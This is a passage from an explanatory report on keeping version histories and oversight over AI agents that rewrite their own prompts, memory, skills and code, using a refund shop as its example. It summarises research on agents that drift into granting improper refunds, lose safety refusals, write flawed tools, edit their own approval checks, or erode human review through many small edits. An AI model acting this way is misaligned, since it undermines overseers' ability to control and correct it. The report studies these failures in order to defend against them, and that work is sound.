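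It is less clear which rule would cover the memory note. Suppose the note said that gold customers need no proof of income. The documentation has to describe relevant changes "made by the provider", and the shop could argue that the agent made this one. That argument is weak, since the shop built the agent and let it write to memory, but the wording does not rule it out. The logging rule is a firmer basis for requiring a record. A note that cancels a check on borrowers could put them at risk, and Article 12 requires logs that help to identify such situations. The shop would then have to keep the log entry for at least six months, but it would not have to show that anyone had approved the note.

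Whether a stockbroker had to keep a history of an agent's change would depend on where the agent saved the text. If the agent changed a customer's account record covered by Rule 17a-4, a firm using the audit-trail option would have to preserve the earlier text and the time of the change. The rule might not apply if the agent saved the same text in a private memory file, even though it would affect the next customer in the same way.

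A federal agency running the agent on a system that CM-3 covers would have to review version 8 and record the decision if the agency's list of controlled changes included prompts. The shop could adopt the same process voluntarily. If the shop's list included memory entries that alter the refund rules, an employee would have to approve the agent's note before any later session could read it.

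## Agents that change their own prompts, skills and memory

A self-updating agent changes its own prompts, skills, memory or code between or during runs. It can produce hundreds of changes, which an employee couldn't approve as easily as a single note. The audit trail would list the agent as the author of every change, so the shop would need some other way to decide which ones the agent may keep.

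### What an agent can change about itself

| The agent... | Example at the shop | How far the effect reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a fact | "Order 1182 arrived damaged" | Runs that retrieve the note |
| Rewrites its instructions | "Offer a refund before asking for photos" | Every run that loads the prompt |
| Writes a reusable skill or tool | A script that checks receipts | Every run that uses the script, including any bug in it |
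| Edits its own code | The part of the harness that asks an employee to approve large refunds | Potentially every check on the agent's other changes |

Where an entry belongs in this table can depend on how the agent later uses it. For example, the agent saved "gold customers need no receipt" as a fact and then followed it as an instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that the same text may be harmless in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a workflow rule.

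### One update cycle for a prompt or playbook

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that improves prompts by trial and error. Suppose the shop gives it 200 old refund requests with the correct decisions. GEPA splits them into feedback cases and selection cases, then works as follows:

1. It starts a pool that contains only the current prompt and scores that prompt on the selection cases.
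2. It picks a prompt from the pool, favouring those that get the best score on the most selection cases.
3. It runs the agent with that prompt on a few feedback cases and collects the transcripts, scores and written comments, such as "paid without a receipt".
4. A language model reads this material and rewrites the prompt.
5. The agent tries the same few cases again. If its average score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, with a record of its parent, and GEPA scores it on the selection cases. Otherwise the new prompt does not enter the pool.
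6. When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the selection cases.

Across six tasks, this beat a standard reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs.

GEPA's pool is a useful version history because it holds every accepted prompt with its parent and scores. The shop could trace a prompt's ancestry to see where a receipt rule disappeared. To find out why, it would also have to keep the run logs, because the pool leaves out rejected prompts and the comments that led to each rewrite. The scores can also be misleading, because if all 200 old requests came with receipts, a prompt would lose no points for dropping the receipt rule.

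Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) changes a playbook, a long list of separate lessons, in small pieces. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, divide the work among three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. The Reflector draws lessons from the attempt, and the Curator turns them into short entries that ordinary code merges into the playbook. An entry might look like this:

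```
id: refund-0017    helpful: 12    harmful: 1
"Look up the order before asking for a receipt."
```

The small pieces are meant to prevent what the paper calls context collapse. In one test of an earlier method, a model rewrote its entire set of notes after each task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes. A version history would have let someone restore the longer notes, but only after noticing the loss.

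ACE's counters provide limited provenance, since a count of 12 does not identify the 12 runs. ACE also updates entries in place and removes duplicates, so the shop would have to save a copy of the playbook after every update to know what it contained on Wednesday.

*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a successor to ACE that also evolves the skill an agent uses to write its context. To explain an entry, an investigator would need both the playbook and the version of the skill used to write that entry.

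### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for an AI agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, whose code changes while its underlying model stays fixed.

In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to be picked, but every agent has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it does well enough. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent's code runs and the agent can still edit software, and otherwise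 discards it.

After 80 cycles, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The archive was important to this result. A version of the system that always built on its latest agent did worse, because one bad edit made later improvements harder. Twice in the ancestry of the best agent, a new version scored below its parent, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded it.

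This method keeps a fuller history than the others described here. Its archive links each surviving agent to its parent and its test scores, and Zhang and colleagues said they would publish the diffs, prompts and configurations. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits. But they warn that the process could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations if the tests do not measure safety.

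The agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents, so they could not tamper with their own history. Newer systems let agents edit more. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a system called Hyperagents that makes the modification procedure editable. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, so one run may have several configurations.

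### Evidence that agents can get worse

In 2025, Shao, Ren and colleagues, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether self-updating makes agents less safe. They call harmful drift of this kind "misevolution". Three of their experiments left the model's weights alone:

| What changed | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A coding agent spent three rounds collecting lessons from ordinary software tasks, then received requests for harmful code | It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4% |
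| Workflow | A program spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to improve its coding scores | The agent refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3% |
| Tools | Agents built on eight models could write a tool for one task and reuse it in a second, riskier one, in 25 pairs of tasks | On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved a vulnerable tool or an unsafe use of one |

The workflow result is surprising because the final workflow looked innocuous. It attempted each task three times and chose the best answer, but the selection step tended to pick the most detailed one, which was often the most harmful when the request was harmful.

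In another experiment, which closely resembles the refund shop, a customer service agent handled 100 rounds of simulated requests and saved its experiences, including customers' ratings. Every ten rounds, the team tested it on ten requests. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, so a record of that memory entry would have looked like a success. After that, the agent associated refunds with good ratings.

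The test was very small and involved only one agent, so the timing of the collapse means little by itself. The team found the same kind of mistake in a larger experiment with seven leading models of the time. They wrote histories for 40 cases in which a shortcut, such as reassuring patients, had earned good feedback, and then presented a situation in which the shortcut was harmful. Several models took the harmful action in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the history. Because the team designed the histories to tempt the agents, the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

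Harmless experience can also reduce safety. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from benign tasks, such as navigating websites. All seven models then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. To check whether longer prompts alone could explain this, the team replaced the lessons with equally long general instructions. On one test, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before learning, 51% afterwards and 38% with the general instructions. The content of the lessons was therefore the likely cause. Most lessons described how to complete a task, and few gave a reason to stop.

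The agents did not recover with more experience. When the team added examples of refusals to the agents' memories, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested nine ways for an agent to carry experience forward in simulated financial trading. They saved the agent's state after each of five updates and retested the same skill each time. With eight of the methods, the agent lost less of an earlier skill, on average, than an agent that kept nothing. With the ninth, SkillOpt, it lost 0.5 points more on average and 5.2 points more in the worst tenth of cases. A company that monitors only the average could miss such losses. The study measured trading performance, so it is not evidence for or against the safety results.

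### Comparing two possible updates

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each update before applying it can miss safety problems, because two updates can get identical test results when only one is safe. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four versions of its program reached the destination in five steps and scored 50 points, but two of them knocked the sushi away. A rule based only on the score and the number of steps cannot distinguish those two from the safe versions.

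DoppelVet looks for this kind of difference before the agent keeps an update. It copies the agent's current state and searches for an alternative update with exactly the same test results but visibly different behaviour. It then runs both updates from the same state, and a language model judges whether the proposed one is riskier than the alternative. Models can favour whichever item they see first, so DoppelVet asks twice, with the order reversed, and averages the two scores:

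risk = ½ (score when shown first + score when shown second)

The agent keeps an update if the risk is low enough and the update passes some fixed checks. If DoppelVet finds no suitable alternative, it leaves the agent unchanged.

The team followed 464 starting programs through ten rounds of self-updating in the simulated worlds. Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, the main competing method, uses four critics that each receive only the proposed update.

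| Method | Programs that accepted a harmful update | Programs that became less safe at some point |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test results | 47.4% | 30.4% |
| Verifier-as-Gatekeeper | 12.7% | 6.7% |
| DoppelVet | 0.9% | 0.4% |

DoppelVet also kept 89.6% of the safe updates, more than the rival methods, so it did not achieve this by rejecting everything.

The improvement was much smaller in a setting closer to the refund shop. The team used each method to choose between memories for a customer service agent and then ran 176 new conversations. The agent broke a policy in 34 of them with DoppelVet's choices and in 40 with the ordinary test's choices, a difference that could be due to chance. A program can try every possible update in a simulated world, which it can't do when the updates are written in sentences.

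Before it applies an update, DoppelVet also writes a receipt that identifies the agent's earlier state, both updates, the test cases, the risk score and the threshold. This is a better approval record than a name and a time, because an investigator can rerun the comparison. But the comparison is between two possible next steps from the agent's current state, so it does not show how much the agent has changed from the version somebody originally approved.

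### LinkedIn's slower method

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer support agent that can improve but does not carry memories directly from one conversation into the next. The agent remembers only what it needs for the current task. It gets longer-lasting knowledge from prompts and other versioned files, which LinkedIn tests before release.

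A program generates new prompts by combining and altering the best existing ones. It treats business rules as fixed and never selects a prompt that breaks one, however well the prompt scores otherwise. LinkedIn tests the selected prompts offline and releases them in stages, often starting with new services that have little traffic. If a release goes wrong, the system can return to the previous version. Similarly, the agent searches the latest snapshot of the help articles, and older snapshots remain available.

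The offline tests score several qualities separately, such as whether LinkedIn's articles support an answer. These scores agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time, compared with 67% for a single overall score, so the choice of test greatly affects what such a system accepts.

LinkedIn compared this system with its old agent, which had a handwritten prompt, for two weeks. It assigned users to one or the other at random:

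| Measure | Old agent | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Questions resolved without a person | 33.7% | 42.7% |
| Cancellations completed without a person | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Cases sent to the right team | 38.2% | 68.8% |

Customer satisfaction and moderation incidents did not get worse. The first two results come from tens of thousands of conversations and the third from 356 labelled decisions per group. The new system differed from the old one in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much the version control contributed. It also does not show how LinkedIn's system compares with an agent that updates its memory immediately.

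This method makes updates slower. The improvement cycle usually runs once a week and takes hours or days, although LinkedIn can start one early if it detects a problem. That is still faster than writing prompts by hand, which could take weeks for one line of business. If the refund shop worked this way, Tuesday's note about gold customers would not have affected Wednesday's refund, but a useful lesson, such as a courier's new procedure for returns, would also have to wait. For an agent that pays out money, a delay of a few days seems reasonable.

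### Explanations and copies

An agent can write a fluent reason for every change it makes, which avoids empty commit messages, but the reason comes from the system whose judgement is in question. In the ACE experiments, the same model did the task, judged what had gone well and wrote the lesson. Even an honest explanation can support a bad rule. The customer service agent could truthfully have written "refunds lead to high ratings". The shop should therefore keep the agent's explanation alongside the run that prompted the change and the test results, but treat only the run and the test results as evidence.

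A change can also spread to other agents and tasks. If the refund agent shares a memory store with an agent that handles complaints, the false rule may reach that agent too. If the complaints agent copies the rule into its own notes, correcting the shared store won't remove the copy. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it unchanged on medical records. The tool had been adequate for the customer data, but it left in patients' ages and postal codes, which can identify them.

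A shop with several agents would need to record which agents received each change so that it could withdraw the change from all of them. Few studies have tested this kind of repair. Chen and colleagues found plenty of research on blocking harmful updates, but little on removing everything derived from them or checking whether the problem returns after the agent resumes learning.

### Five hundred small edits

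Suppose again that the shop's agent also decides who may pay in instalments, a high-risk use. The agent sent 30% of applications to an employee when the shop assessed it. It then makes 500 edits to its own notes, each of which lowers that share by 0.04 percentage points. No single edit comes close to a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. Together, the edits lower the share from 30% to 10%.

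Testing the edits one at a time would not reveal this. With the standard formula for comparing two rates, the shop would need about 21 million test applications per version to detect one edit's effect reliably. It would need about 60 per version to detect the edits' total effect, but it would have to compare the latest agent with the one it originally assessed.

The edits add up because they all move the share in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.04 points, 500 edits would typically move it by only about 0.04 × √500, or 0.9 points. But an agent that learns from speed or customer ratings will tend to keep edits that avoid a slow human review. Chen and colleagues describe this as a possible cause of drift, since evidence that an update was useful once does not authorize its use everywhere.

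Edits can also interact. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) warns that individually harmless skills can do harm when combined. A set of 500 edits contains 124,750 pairs, far too many to test.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a change to an agent requires a new assessment. In an example from *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), an update cut how often a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%. Even this change has no threshold to be measured against, so the paper leaves the need for a new assessment as a legal question.

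A regulator could argue that the current agent should be compared with the one originally assessed, because the definition refers to the *initial* assessment. The shop might respond that it made 500 separate changes and none was substantial. The regulator's reading is more convincing, since otherwise a company could avoid the rule by making a large change in small steps. But the text has no express rule that small changes add up.

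Even under that reading, it is hard to say when the duty began. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a substantially modified system as a "new" one, but nothing in the definition identifies which of the 500 edits made the old system new.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls this kind of drift the hardest case because a provider that cannot detect it cannot know whether its assessment still applies. The paper therefore recommends keeping versions of everything that shapes the agent while it runs, including memory. The shop should keep a runnable copy of the assessed configuration for as long as the agent is in use. Anthropic usually keeps memory history for 30 days, which would be far too short.

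### Limits that people can set in advance

The Act exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning, provided that the initial assessment covered them. The shop can assess the process that decides which sentences the agent keeps, and the limits on their total effect, even though it cannot assess 500 sentences that the agent has not written yet. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) applies this idea to an agent that handles credit. Its method records each adaptation as a versioned, tested change and maps these records to the Act's rule on planned changes. According to the paper, US financial regulators have no equivalent template for agents.

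A plan that says only "the agent will improve its notes" would permit almost anything. The shop could set more specific limits:

| Limit | Example | If the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| What may change | Notes about products and couriers, but not payment limits, receipt rules, permissions or logs | The system rejects the edit |
| Total effect | Employees must see at least 25% of credit applications | Updating stops and the shop reviews all the edits |
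| Number of edits | 50 between full tests | Further edits wait |
| Spread | One agent, until the edit passes tests for another agent's work | Other agents cannot load the edit |

In the earlier example, the share would fall below 25% after 125 edits. A full test every 50 edits would catch this at the 150th edit, when the share would be 24%. The shop would need about 850 test applications per version to reliably detect a fall from 30% to 24%, but it can run these tests automatically on old applications.

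Researchers have built several kinds of gate that could enforce such limits. The strictest, in *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026), lets an agent choose only from a catalogue of changes that people have already written. This is easy to check, but the agent cannot learn anything its designers did not think of. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* places each new skill in a "cold" tier, where it cannot influence the agent's decisions until it passes further checks.

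In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new rules for itself, but a program outside the agent controls which ones are kept. A rule becomes permanent only if it fixes the failure that prompted it and does not make results much worse on a protected set of other cases. The program also retests all the active rules together, which addresses the problem of accumulating rules more directly than checking each new rule does. The team found that rules that helped in one place did damage elsewhere often enough to affect which rules were kept.

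All these gates depend on someone choosing the right tests. If none of the shop's protected cases involves a customer without a receipt, a rule that skips the receipt check will pass.

### Whether a person should review every change

One bad entry can affect every later run, as the collapse after a single well-rated refund suggests. This is the best argument for having a person read every change. A person may also notice errors that no test covers. An employee who read "gold customers need no receipt" would probably have seen within seconds that it was false, even if every automatic check had passed.

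Changes meant to improve safety need checking too. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built agents that write their own safety tools. With two of the models, more than 20% of the new tools had security flaws on average. A separate auditing agent reduced the share considerably, for example from 44.8% to 8.2% for one model's programming tools. A language model did the scoring, so these figures are approximate, but they show that an independent check can help even without a human reviewer.

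Reviewing every edit takes a lot of staff time. At five minutes each, 500 edits would take one employee about 42 hours. A shop might accept that for one agent that pays out money, but not for 50 agents, and reviewers with that many edits to read might start approving them unread. Review also delays corrections, so an agent keeps making mistakes that a pending edit is meant to prevent.

A more serious objection is that reading every edit would not have caught the fall from 30% to 10%, because each edit would have looked reasonable and had an effect too small to notice. A company that relied on individual review could approve all 500 edits in good faith and believe it still controlled the agent.

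The shop should therefore have a person approve every change that affects who gets money, what the agent may do, or how the shop tests and records its behaviour. Automatic checks can handle notes about couriers and products, with an employee reading a random sample. The shop also needs to compare the whole agent with its last approved version at fixed intervals, and to stop the updates if a comparison is missed. It would have to sort changes into these two groups without relying on the agent's own labels, because the agent filed the gold-customer rule as an ordinary fact.
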